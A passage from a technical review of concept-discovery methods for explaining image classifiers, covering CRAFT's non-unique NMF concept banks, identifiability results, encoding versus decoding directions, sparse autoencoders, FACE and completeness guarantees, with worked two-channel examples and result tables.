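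Boubekki and colleagues found that registers made little difference to NAVE's localisation scores and concluded that the stray tokens affect only backgrounds. Their test is weak evidence for that conclusion because they used the small and medium DINOv2 models, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no marked high-norm tokens. The score also depends only on the region that best fits the object, so it would miss most errors in the background.

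Registers normally have to be present during training, so they don't help someone explain an existing network that lacks them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations while the network runs, without retraining it. Because this changes the network being explained, a user should check that its predictions stay the same.

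### Negative activations

Transformer activations can be negative, so CRAFT's ordinary NMF doesn't apply to them. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023) uses the simplest workaround, rescaling a ViT's activations to between 0 and 1. But if the original values range from −3 to 5, an activation of 0 becomes 0.375, so a channel with no response now looks moderately active. NMF then has to use part of its concept bank to reproduce this constant background.

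In that experiment, the maps were vertical bands, each corresponding to one patch. The paper attributes the bands to the way a ViT encodes position. An error in arranging the tokens as a grid could also have caused them, since NAVE gets recognisable maps from ViT tokens. Semi-NMF accepts negative activations, so it doesn't need the rescaling.

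## When two discovered concepts are the same concept

Suppose CRAFT returns a concept bank for "chain saw" in which vector 3 stands for saw blades. On a second run, the blades might appear as vector 17, share a vector with tree trunks, or be spread over two vectors. The order of the vectors is arbitrary, so a new number doesn't matter. A change in the vectors themselves is more serious because the same prediction by the same network could then have two different explanations.

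A similar question arises when one changes the number of concepts, the pictures, the class, the layer or the network. Vectors from the same layer of the same network have the same channels, so one can compare them directly, for instance by cosine similarity. Vectors from different layers or networks have different channels, so one can only compare their responses to the same pictures.

### Two concept banks for the same activations

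Take a layer with only two channels and two pictures with the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). NMF with two concepts can fit them exactly in more than one way:

| | Concept vectors | Coefficients of picture 1 | Coefficients of picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Bank B | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In bank A, both pictures are mixtures of the same two concepts, while in bank B, each picture contains a single concept that the other picture lacks. Both banks have a reconstruction error of zero, so we can't use the error to choose between them. There are infinitely many other solutions, because the concept vectors only have to be free of negative entries and enclose the activations between them. The first concept can point anywhere between (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the second anywhere between (1, 2) and (0, 1).

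The choice of bank also changes the explanation of a prediction. Suppose a class has weights of 3 and −1 on the two channels, so the logit of picture 1 is 5 (ignoring the constant). With bank A, the first concept adds 6 to the logit and the second subtracts 1. With bank B, a single concept adds all 5. One unit of the second concept lowers the logit by 1 in bank A but raises it by 1 in bank B. Someone looking for concepts that count against the class would find one in bank A and none in bank B.

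In general, one can insert any invertible matrix $R$ and its inverse between the two factors without changing their product:

$$UW^{\top} = (UR)(R^{-1}W^{\top})$$

If neither $UR$ nor $R^{-1}W^{\top}$ has a negative entry, the result is another valid NMF solution. Some choices of $R$ are harmless because they only reorder the concepts or change their scale. The factorisation is unique in the sense that matters if there are no others. (This assumes an exact fit that needs all the concepts.)

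The concepts are guaranteed to be unique if each has a pure picture, which contains no other concept, and a private channel, to which no other concept contributes. The pure pictures ensure that $R$ has no negative entries, and the private channels do the same for $R^{-1}$. A non-negative matrix whose inverse is also non-negative can only reorder and rescale the concepts. In the example, each bank meets only one requirement, since bank A has no pure pictures and bank B has no private channels. Adding two pictures with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) would rule out every bank except A.

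CRAFT probably comes closer to meeting the first part of the condition than the second. A small crop is often nearly pure because it shows little except blade or bark. Private channels are less likely, because Fong and Vedaldi found channels like number 66, which responds to sheep, horses and cows. Weaker conditions can also be enough, and real activations never fit exactly, so failing this condition doesn't prove that a bank is arbitrary. But it does mean that a low reconstruction error is no evidence that CRAFT has found the right concepts.

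### What CRAFT's low variance measured

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a unique solution, but they find it reassuring that their experiments showed low variance between runs. Those experiments were the deletion and insertion tests, so low variance means that the logit curves, each averaged over a very large number of images, were similar. The concept vectors may still have differed. If a few concepts account for most of the logit in every bank, the curves can look alike even when the banks divide the activations differently.

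The starting point may also hide some of the variation between runs. CRAFT begins with a solution from scikit-learn, whose solver starts from a singular value decomposition of the activations. This decomposition hardly varies when repeated on the same data, so runs start in nearly the same place and tend to finish in the same place, even if other solutions fit equally well.

The later comparison by Fel, Boutin and colleagues did examine the concepts themselves, and NMF's changed by 0.14 between subsets of the data on ResNet50. If this is a cosine distance, the cosine similarity was 0.86, and the average vector turned by about 31 degrees. Unrelated vectors can also have a high similarity if they have no negative entries. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Concept vectors contain more zeros, so unrelated ones should be less similar than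 this, but we would need to know how much less to judge the 0.86.

PCA's concepts changed far more, even though its solution for a given dataset is normally unique apart from signs. A unique solution can still change a lot when the data change a little. If two components explain nearly the same amount of variance, adding a few pictures can rotate both of them.

Fel and colleagues suggest sparsity constraints as a promising way to make NMF more reliable. These would reduce the number of solutions, but the result depends on which factor they apply to. In the example, preferring zeros in the coefficients selects bank B, and preferring zeros in the concept vectors selects bank A. Either choice relies on an assumption about what concepts are like, which may be wrong.

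Changing the number of concepts has a similar effect. With one concept instead of two, the best NMF solution for the example is (1, 1), with a coefficient of 1.5 for each picture. This solution leaves a tenth of the squared activations unexplained. Neither bank A nor bank B contains (1, 1), so going from one concept to two replaces the original concept, whereas PCA would keep it and add a second. A CRAFT bank of 26 concepts need not contain any of the vectors from a bank of 25. A concept that appears at several values of $r$ is better supported than one that appears only at $r = 25$.

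### When one can recover the true concepts

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) suppose that known components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generated the images. They ask whether a discovery method is guaranteed to recover these components, and call them identifiable if it is.

Write $z$ for the true amounts of the components in a picture and $e$ for the network's activations. Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder stores the components linearly, so $e = Dz$ for some invertible matrix $D$. A discovery method returns a matrix $M$ with one concept direction per row. It succeeds if

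$$Me = PSz$$

for every picture, where $P$ only changes the order of the components and $S$ only changes their scale. Each discovered concept then measures exactly one true component.

A ResNet50 that labelled a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern" shows why it matters to separate concepts. Most jack-o'-lantern photographs have dark backgrounds, and the explanation correctly showed that "darkness" contributed to the mistake. If the method had mixed darkness with another component in one vector, a user could have blamed the wrong component. But darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are hard to separate because they often occur together.

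Leemann and colleagues give four sets of conditions under which recovery is guaranteed:

| Method | Conditions on the components | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The encoder stores them at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Statistically independent, at most one with a normal distribution | None beyond $e = Dz$ |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Any distribution, even strongly correlated | Each component changes different pixels |
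| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Any distribution, even strongly correlated | The components' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary between pictures |

DMA and IMA, two new methods from the same paper, require an encoder that ignores any change to the picture that the components can't produce. Both use gradients, which show how each candidate concept responds to each pixel. DMA chooses the directions $M$ so that these gradient maps overlap as little as possible. Components that always occur together can't be separated by their statistics, but they can be separated by their positions in the picture. For example, a saw blade and a pair of jeans occupy different pixels even if every photograph contains both.

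DMA fails when two components affect the same pixels, as the colour and width of a single object do. IMA can handle some of these cases because it requires the effects to be at right angles rather than on separate pixels, but it also needs their strengths to vary. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky that one could divide equally well into left and right halves or upper and lower halves. If both parts always affect the picture in the same way, there is no basis for choosing between the two divisions.

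The methods behaved as predicted on two artificial datasets. In one, three bars changed brightness and a fourth moved, each in its own part of the picture, and only DMA recovered the components perfectly. In the other, a single bar varied in colour, width and vertical position, and only IMA succeeded.

Results with trained encoders were much worse. Leemann and colleagues used pictures of simple 3D shapes with six components, such as floor colour and orientation, and made two of them correlated. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely each discovered concept matched one true component. Across four kinds of autoencoder and three correlated pairs, DMA scored between 0.51 and 0.75. It beat PCA and ICA in nearly every case, and improved on the autoencoder's own axes by up to 29%.

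They also trained a classifier, which is closer to the networks that CRAFT explains. Without correlations, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. When floor and background colour were moderately correlated, ICA fell to 0.31 and DMA scored 0.39. DMA was then the best method, but most of its concepts were still mixtures. The classifier was small, with six activations, and was trained on pictures that six components fully account for.

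For a realistic test, they applied DMA to a ResNet50 trained on bird species and extracted 30 concepts. The first concept ranged from mostly black birds to white birds, and matched the dataset's label for white as the main colour. Nobody knows the true components of bird photographs, so they couldn't score this result in the same way.

Leemann and colleagues call identifiability a minimal requirement for concept discovery, because a method that can't recover known components gives us no reason to trust it on unknown ones. None of their four results covers NMF, and all four assume as many concepts as there are dimensions, whereas CRAFT extracts 25 concepts from 2,048 channels. Leemann and colleagues also admit that the assumptions behind their guarantees don't strictly hold in most practical cases. The results are most useful as a warning about correlated concepts. If jeans appear in most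 photographs of chain saws, neither PCA nor ICA is guaranteed to give jeans a separate vector.

### One label, many vectors

With labelled concepts, one can test whether a concept has the same vector in different pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues did this by fitting a separate Net2Vec-style vector, which they call a local concept embedding, to each picture. They used single pictures because fitting one vector to even 50 to 100 pictures averages out the smaller variants of a concept.

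They took 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals from the validation images of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. This gave them 3,212 outlines in 2,382 pictures. They added 165 pictures of capybaras, which the networks hadn't seen in training, and ran a second set of tests on PASCAL VOC, a simpler dataset. Each vector had to separate the object in one picture from the rest of that picture.

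Mikriukov and colleagues then merged similar vectors into larger and larger clusters, without using the labels. To choose the final clusters, they started from the largest and undid the merges, stopping when at least 80% of a cluster belonged to one category or when the clusters became too small (5% of the data). Purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If every category had its own region of activation space, purity would be close to 1.

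| Network | COCO, earlier layer | COCO, last layer | VOC, earlier layer | VOC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| ViT | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Swin | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv5 (detector) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DETR (detector) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

With about 20 equally common categories, random clusters would have a purity somewhat above 0.05. The vectors therefore contain a lot of information about the category, but most clusters are mixed. The four classifiers separate categories best in the last layer, while the two object detectors do so in earlier layers. The number of clusters on COCO, about 17 to 21, depends heavily on the 5% rule, so it isn't evidence of how many variants the concepts have.

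All the networks poorly separated cars, trucks and buses, as well as buses and trains, and cats and dogs. Mikriukov and colleagues found two reasons for the confusion between vehicles. The "truck" label covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, which look quite different. COCO's annotators also labelled some vehicles as both a car and a truck, which produces two nearly identical vectors with different labels. So part of the overlap comes from the labels rather than the networks.

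Background explains some of the other similarities between concepts. Boats and elephants were close together in three networks, apparently because both often appear in or near water. A local vector only has to separate an object from its own surroundings, so a cat in front of a monitor gets a vector that partly means "not monitor". The vectors most similar to it came from other cats with monitors. Across the dataset, more than 20% of nearest neighbours belonged to a different category.

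These vectors could differ even if the network represents the cats the same way. ViT has 768 channels but only 196 patches per picture, so each fit has far more weights to choose than positions to classify, and many different vectors could outline the same cat equally well. Mikriukov and colleagues start every fit from zero, which makes the choice fairly consistent. When they added faint noise to the pictures (1% of the maximum pixel value), the old and new vectors had an average correlation of at least 0.95 in every network except Swin. With 10% noise, the averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Even so, as with near and distant cars, one shared vector may work for cats whose own vectors differ.

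### Matching across classes, layers and networks

CRAFT builds a separate concept bank for each class, so the same concept number can refer to different concepts in different classes. If the banks for "golf ball" and "chain saw" come from the same layer, one can compare their vectors to look for a shared "grass" concept. But the two grass vectors may differ because one class shows grass with golf balls and the other shows it with sawdust, and there is no natural similarity cut-off for treating two vectors as the same. It also helps to score each class's crops on the other class's grass vector. If the golf-ball crops that score highest on their own grass vector also score highest on the one for "chain saw", the two vectors are interchangeable for most purposes.

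Factorising the crops from both classes together would instead give them a single concept bank. But NMF favours common, strong patterns, so a concept that matters to only one of many classes might not get a vector.

One can follow groups of pictures between layers, as CRAFT does when it splits a concept into sub-concepts. Kroeger and Bindschaedler cluster the activations at several layers and record which cluster each picture belongs to at each one. They tested this on a small network trained to tell cats from dogs, using pictures in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. They ran 10,000 pictures through the network and clustered the activations at four layers. One sequence of clusters contained 4,578 pictures, all but two with a blue patch. The "blue patch" group therefore stayed together through all four layers, although its cluster number changed from 0 to 1.

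This was an easy case, with two dominant colours and only two or three clusters per layer. In a separate task on hair colour, Kroeger and Bindschaedler added noise to the pictures, and 96% of the cluster assignments stayed the same. This doesn't show whether clustering the same activations again would produce the same groups.

Net2Vec compares networks through their tables of similarities between labelled concepts, but discovered concepts have no labels for matching the tables' entries. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* instead runs the same images through both networks and looks for concepts whose coefficients rise and fall together. If a concept in one network has coefficients of 0, 2, 5, 1 and 0 on five pictures, and a concept in another has 1, 4, 9, 2 and 1, their correlation is 0.997 despite the difference in scale.

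Correlation can produce false matches when concepts occur together. If nearly every picture with a saw blade also shows a tree trunk, "blade" in one network will correlate with "trunk" in the other. Comparing where the concepts appear reduces this risk, because the blade and the trunk are in different parts of the picture. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* matches concepts by the overlap between the regions they mark.

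One-to-one matching can also miss a concept that another network has divided in two. Suppose one network has a single vector for "dog" and another has separate vectors for long-haired and short-haired dogs. Neither correlates strongly with "dog", but their sum does. Before concluding that a network lacks a concept, one should check whether some combination of its other concepts can predict it.

### Larger dictionaries and their stability

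Sparse autoencoders are designed for much larger sets of vectors than CRAFT's banks. Researchers call these sets dictionaries, and they often have more directions than the layer has channels. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(xE + b), \qquad \hat{x} = zD$$

where $x$ is the activations at one position. The matrix $E$ and the constants $b$ produce a score for each direction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The rows of $D$ are the directions themselves, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Once this is done, decomposing a new picture takes a single matrix multiplication, whereas CRAFT has to solve an optimisation problem.

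If there are more directions than channels, the results of Leemann and colleagues don't apply, because inverting a matrix no longer recovers the coefficients. An autoencoder then depends on sparsity to choose between many possible descriptions. Training also starts from random values, and autoencoders trained on similar data can end up with quite different dictionaries.

The Archetypal SAE, a variant from 2025, addresses this by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. A relaxed version also allows small departures from the average. For the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), the strict rule leaves only one possible pair of concepts, the activations themselves, so every run would return bank B. This answer is stable, but it is correct only if each concept sometimes appears almost alone. If the two pictures were mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1), every run would return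 the wrong concepts. Agreement between runs is therefore a necessary check on a concept bank, but it doesn't prove that the concepts are correct.

### Directions, regions, subspaces and curves

So far, two concepts have counted as the same if their vectors point in the same direction. This assumes that a concept is a direction, which is true by construction in Net2Vec, CRAFT and ordinary sparse autoencoders. The best argument for this assumption in the final block of a ResNet is that the head is linear. A class score depends on the activations only through their sum along one direction, so directions are enough to describe how the block affects any score. Labelled concepts also support the assumption to some extent, since a single Net2Vec vector can often outline an object in many different pictures.

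But a concept can affect a score through one direction and still occupy a more complicated part of activation space. In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed representing a concept as a region, using a classifier whose boundary can be curved. A region can cover a concept with several variants, such as near and distant cars, that no single vector describes well. Mikriukov and colleagues object that the method still assumes a clean border between concepts. Their mixed clusters of cars, trucks and buses suggest that such borders often don't exist, although the double labels account for some of the mixing.

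In a 2025 study of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, Fel and another group of co-authors suggested more specifically that the activations for a patch are a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture would be drawn from its own set of reference points, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours, and a concept would be a region around a reference point. The attention mechanism gives this some support, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output always lies in the region that those vectors enclose. But this is true of every transformer, and it doesn't guarantee that the corners of the region mean anything to a person.

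Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, represent a concept by a subspace, which is a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. Their block-sparse featurizers are sparse autoencoders that sort the directions into small blocks and switch whole blocks on or off:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

$S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ gives the position within that block. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, as an ordinary coefficient does. The position shows which version of the concept is present. In one block for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes have different positions.

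The first test used artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other shapes. The block-sparse versions reconstructed each shape with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97 (1 would be perfect), while an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached about 0.53 because it split each shape into separate directions. This is unsurprising, since the data follow the model that the blocks assume.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues have stronger evidence from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, because nobody designed its activations to fit the method. They calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits, and they needed fewer than single directions at every dictionary size tested. Much of the reduction comes from needing fewer bits to list which parts of the dictionary are active. Picking 10 out of 1,000 blocks of three directions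 takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 for picking 30 out of 3,000 separate directions. Even when blocks had 16 directions available, the average block used only about three.

This suggests that many concepts in DINOv3 have more than one dimension, but a shorter description isn't necessarily more accurate. The result is also an average, so some concepts may still be well described by a single direction. The activations come from individual patches in a transformer, so the average might be different for a ResNet's pooled activations.

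The clearest evidence for a curved set comes from an early layer of InceptionV1, an older convolutional classifier. Researchers had already found a family of channels there that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. Sparse autoencoders revealed more curve-detecting directions, which filled most of the gaps between the channels. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found a single block that responds to curves at every orientation. As they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, its position in the block traced a closed loop.

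The loop was more complicated than a circle. About 59% of the variance repeated every 360 degrees, 18% every 180 degrees and 12% every 120 degrees. The 180-degree part would explain why some of the curve-detecting channels respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Orientation is an especially favourable case, though, because it is naturally circular, and a concept such as "ski pants" has no obvious equivalent.

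If concepts can have several dimensions, some of the disagreement between sparse autoencoders may come from describing the same concept with different directions. Suppose the orientations of a curve form a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might cover the circle with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another with directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315. The best match for each direction would have a cosine of only 0.71, so a one-to-one comparison might show no shared concepts, even though both sets of directions span the same plane. Comparing the planes would distinguish these harmless differences from cases where two runs found different concepts.

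## Whether the concepts are the ones the network uses

A concept bank can be stable and easy to recognise and still be wrong about how the network reaches its predictions. Suppose someone explains a "chain saw" prediction by saying that the network uses the concept "blade". This can mean four different things, and a method may test one of them without testing the others:

| Claim | Net2Vec | CRAFT |
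|---|---|---|
| One can tell from the activations whether there is a blade | Tests it on labelled pictures | Leaves it to a person who looks at the crops |
| "Blade" and the other concepts together reproduce the activations | No test | Minimises the error |
| The head makes the same prediction from the reproduced activations | No test | No test |
| Changing the amount of "blade" changes the output as claimed | No test | Tests it on the reproduced activations |

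CRAFT's Sobol indices, like its insertion and deletion tests, are computed from the product $UW^{\top}$ instead of the network's activations, so they describe the network only to the extent that this product leads to the same prediction. For the class "train", Bhusal and colleagues found that only 40% of correct predictions stayed correct when the product replaced the activations. Many importance scores for that class would therefore describe a calculation that gives the wrong answer. CRAFT also changes coefficients rather than photographs, so it can't show what the network would do if someone removed the blade from the photograph.

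### A network with random weights

When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, it grouped crops by colour and no longer found blades or engines. This check comes from research on heatmaps. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) note in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* that some heatmap methods fail it because they produce similar explanations for trained and untrained networks.

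Passing the check shows that CRAFT's concepts depend on what the network has learned, but not that the head uses them, because the check randomizes the encoder and the head together.

Randomising only the head, while keeping the encoder and the crops, would be more informative. The concept bank would stay the same because NMF never uses the head, so only the importance scores could change. The claim that the network uses a concept therefore depends entirely on those scores.

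### Reading a concept and writing it

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Take a layer with two channels, and suppose that a blade raises only channel 1 while bright light raises both channels equally. With an amount $\alpha$ of blade and an amount $\beta$ of light, the activations are

$$x = \alpha\,(1, 0) + \beta\,(1, 1)$$

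The vector (1, 0) is the encoding direction of "blade", the direction in which the concept changes the activations. But one can't detect blades from channel 1 alone. A picture with 2 units of blade and 3 of light has activations (5, 3), and one with no blade and 5 units of light has (5, 5). Channel 1 is 5 in both. Subtracting channel 2 gives 2 and 0, the correct amounts of blade. The decoding direction, which is used to measure the concept from the activations, is therefore (1, −1), with a large negative weight on a channel that blades don't affect.

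Using the decoding direction to work out a concept's effect on a class can give badly wrong answers:

| Class weights | Real effect of one unit of blade on the score | Effect calculated from the decoding direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |

TCAV makes this mistake because its concept vector comes from a classifier trained to detect the concept. For the class with weights (0, −2), the class score would rise along (1, −1) for every picture, so TCAV would give "blade" the maximum score of 1 even though blades have no effect on the class. Net2Vec's vectors are also decoding directions, so multiplying them by a class's weights can produce the same error.

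CRAFT is better suited to this problem. The columns of $W$ are encoding directions, since CRAFT adds them up to rebuild the activations, and it fits the coefficients of all the concepts together. With the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) in its bank, it would correctly find 2 units of blade and 3 of light in (5, 3). However, NMF's factors aren't unique, and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce every picture just as well. With that bank, the first concept's coefficient is 5 in both pictures and still mixes "blade" with "light".

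### Learning both directions together

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both directions for each concept without using labels. Given a decoding direction $w$ and its reading $z = w\cdot x$, they estimate the encoding direction from the covariance between the activations and the reading:

$$\hat s = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, z)}{\mathrm{var}(z)}$$

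This is the average change in each channel when the reading rises by one unit. In the two-channel example, it is (1, 0) if blades and light vary independently. If pictures with more blade also tend to be brighter, the estimate includes some of the effect of light. With an extra half unit of light per unit of blade, the result is (1.5, 0.5).

Real concepts are rarely independent. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the amounts of the two are negatively correlated. Doumanoglou and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the patches in which the detector finds the concept, and they assume that the amounts of different concepts vary independently among those patches. The method recovered the encoding directions perfectly on artificial data with three concepts and eight channels, but that data was designed to satisfy the assumption.

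To find the decoding directions, the method learns a set of linear detectors, favoring sets in which each patch activates only a few. It also shifts a picture's activations to a point on every detector's decision boundary, and adjusts the directions until the prediction the network's head makes from that point is as uncertain as possible. The reasoning is that a picture without clear concepts shouldn't have a clear class. This seems sensible, although a network could have a default class that it predicts when there is no evidence.

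Nobody knows the true encoding directions of a real network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked theirs indirectly. They changed the pixels of a picture containing a concept step by step to raise the detector's reading, then compared the direction in which the activations had moved with the estimated encoding direction. In a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for about 90% of the concepts. This result is encouraging, but the threshold is not very strict. In the two-channel example, the encoding and decoding directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and confusing them still gives the wrong effect on a class.

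The same experiments show that easily readable directions need not be the influential ones. Doumanoglou and colleagues named each detector after the concept in Broden that it matched best and measured its precision, the share of detected patches that really contain the concept. They also moved the activations along each direction and measured how consistently the probability of each class rose or fell. These are their results for a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, with 448 directions per method:

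| Method | Average precision of the detectors | Average influence on the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Direction pairs (two versions) | 0.82 and 0.83 | 0.61 and 0.59 |
| NMF | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The order is exactly reversed, but this pattern doesn't hold in every network. In EfficientNet and Inception-v3 the methods differed in influence by only 0.01 or 0.02, and in VGG16 the new method was ahead on influence too. The measure averages over all classes, which gives higher scores to directions that mix many concepts and so affect many classes a little. A pure "blade" direction should affect only a few classes, so a low average wouldn't be a fault. NMF found one set of directions for all classes here, so the comparison is weak evidence about CRAFT, which uses a separate bank for each class.

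### When a small error changes the class

Even a bank with a low reconstruction error can lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose "shovel" has weights of 1 and 5 on two channels, and "snowplow" has weights of 1.3 and 1. Here are a picture's activations and two possible reconstructions:

| Activations | Squared error | "Shovel" | "Snowplow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the original | 0 | 15 | 14 |
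| (10, 0.5) | 0.25 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| (8, 1) | 4 | 13 | 11.4 |

NMF minimizes reconstruction error, so it selects the reconstruction (10, 0.5), which changes the predicted class. The other reconstruction has 16 times the error but keeps the predicted class, because most of its error is in a channel that hardly separates shovels from snowplows.

FACE, the method by Bhusal and colleagues, adds a term for this to the quantity that NMF minimises:

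$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\left\|A - UW^{\top}\right\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, q\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p$ is the head's class probabilities for the real activations, and $q$ is its class probabilities for the reconstructed ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 if the two agree and grows as they differ more. If shovel and snowplow were the only classes, the divergence would be 0.46 for (10, 0.5) and 0.03 for (8, 1). FACE would therefore choose (8, 1) if the weight $\lambda$ were above about 4.4.

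The usual NMF solvers can't handle the extra term, so FACE changes $U$ and $W$ in small steps that reduce the total, and sets any negative entries to zero after each step. Like CRAFT, it extracts 25 concepts per class.

The table compares the two methods on ImageNet, the everyday scenes of COCO and the celebrity faces of CelebA:

| Network and pictures | Error, CRAFT | Error, FACE | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE |
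|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE stays closer to the original probabilities in all six cases, though only slightly for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. In a separate check on correctly classified pictures, none of the ResNet-34's predictions changed with FACE's reconstructions. FACE also did better than CRAFT in every insertion and deletion test. ICE provides the clearest evidence that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee similar probabilities. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods (0.296) but the highest KL divergence (0.359).

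It's less clear that the new term is responsible for the improvement. CRAFT minimises only the reconstruction error, so FACE shouldn't be able to beat it on that measure, yet it does in four of the six rows. The two methods must differ in some other way, perhaps in how well their solvers work. Bhusal and colleagues also report that $\lambda = 0.00001$ was enough for a marked improvement on ImageNet and COCO. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the KL term would then add about 0.000002 to a total of 0.25, which could hardly change the result unless their code scales the two terms differently from the formula.

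The KL term does limit how much the two sets of probabilities can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, their absolute differences sum to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This bound is loose at the ImageNet average of 0.22, where it allows up to a third of the probability to move to other classes. Bhusal and colleagues also argue that a small KL divergence makes the network behave almost linearly around the reconstructed activations. That doesn't follow, because matching outputs at one point doesn't determine how fast they change nearby.

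A more basic limitation is that the new term depends on $U$ and $W$ only through their product. If two banks divide the same product into different concepts, FACE gives both the same total, so the total can't be used to choose between them. Bhusal and colleagues expect the term to help separate useful concepts from spurious ones, but it can do this only by changing the product.

In Bhusal and colleagues' examples, CRAFT ranks the head as the most important concept for pictures of rabbits, while FACE ranks the fur on the body first. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlights hair and FACE highlights facial features. They conclude that FACE shows what the network relies on. FACE matches the network's predictions better, which makes this more plausible, but a concept bank can match every prediction and still divide the activations wrongly. They also did not test whether people find FACE's concepts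 easier or harder to understand.

### What completeness guarantees

Another test of a bank is whether its concepts contain enough information to recover the network's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define this property so that it applies to CRAFT, ICE, FACE and sparse autoencoders. They treat each method as an encoder that turns activations into coefficients and a decoder that turns coefficients back into activations.

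Write $g(x)$ for the activations, $u(x)$ for the concept coefficients and $f(x) = h(g(x))$ for the network's output. The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest error that any function $\eta$ could achieve when predicting the output from the coefficients alone:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \inf_{\eta}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x) - \eta(u(x))\|^2}$$

A definition from 2020 measures how well concepts predict the correct labels. The newer one measures how well they predict the network's own output, including its mistakes, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation.

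One possible choice of $\eta$ is to rebuild the activations and run the original head. The error from doing this is the fidelity error (FE), so the MCE can't be larger than the FE. The head, in turn, can enlarge an error in the activations only by a limited factor $L$. With RE for the reconstruction error, this gives

$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L\cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

For a single class score in the final block, after pooling, $L$ is the length of the class's weight vector. The difference between "shovel" and "snowplow" in the example above has weights of −0.3 and 4, so $L$ is about 4. The reconstruction (10, 0.5) is off by 0.5, so the guarantee allows the difference to change by up to 2, and it does change by 2. The reconstruction (8, 1) is off by 2, so the guarantee allows a change of up to 8, but the actual change is 0.6.

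On a ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the guarantee always held but was loose. They tested five kinds of decomposition, including PCA, NMF and k-means, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the guaranteed maximum after pooling. Before pooling it was about a tenth, because errors at different positions partly cancel when the network averages them. These ratios hardly depended on the method. Most of the gap arises because the errors are spread over many directions, while $L$ describes the worst case, in which they all lie in the direction to which the head is most sensitive. They also trained new heads on the coefficients, but this reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the missing information was not in the coefficients.

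The framework also covers the contributions of single concepts. If the head is linear, the contributions $u_i c_i$ and the constant add up to the rebuilt score, so their sum differs from the real score by exactly the fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues also give a guarantee for the nonlinear case, but when they tried a nonlinear decoder, the guaranteed bound was roughly 250 to 700 times larger than the actual errors.

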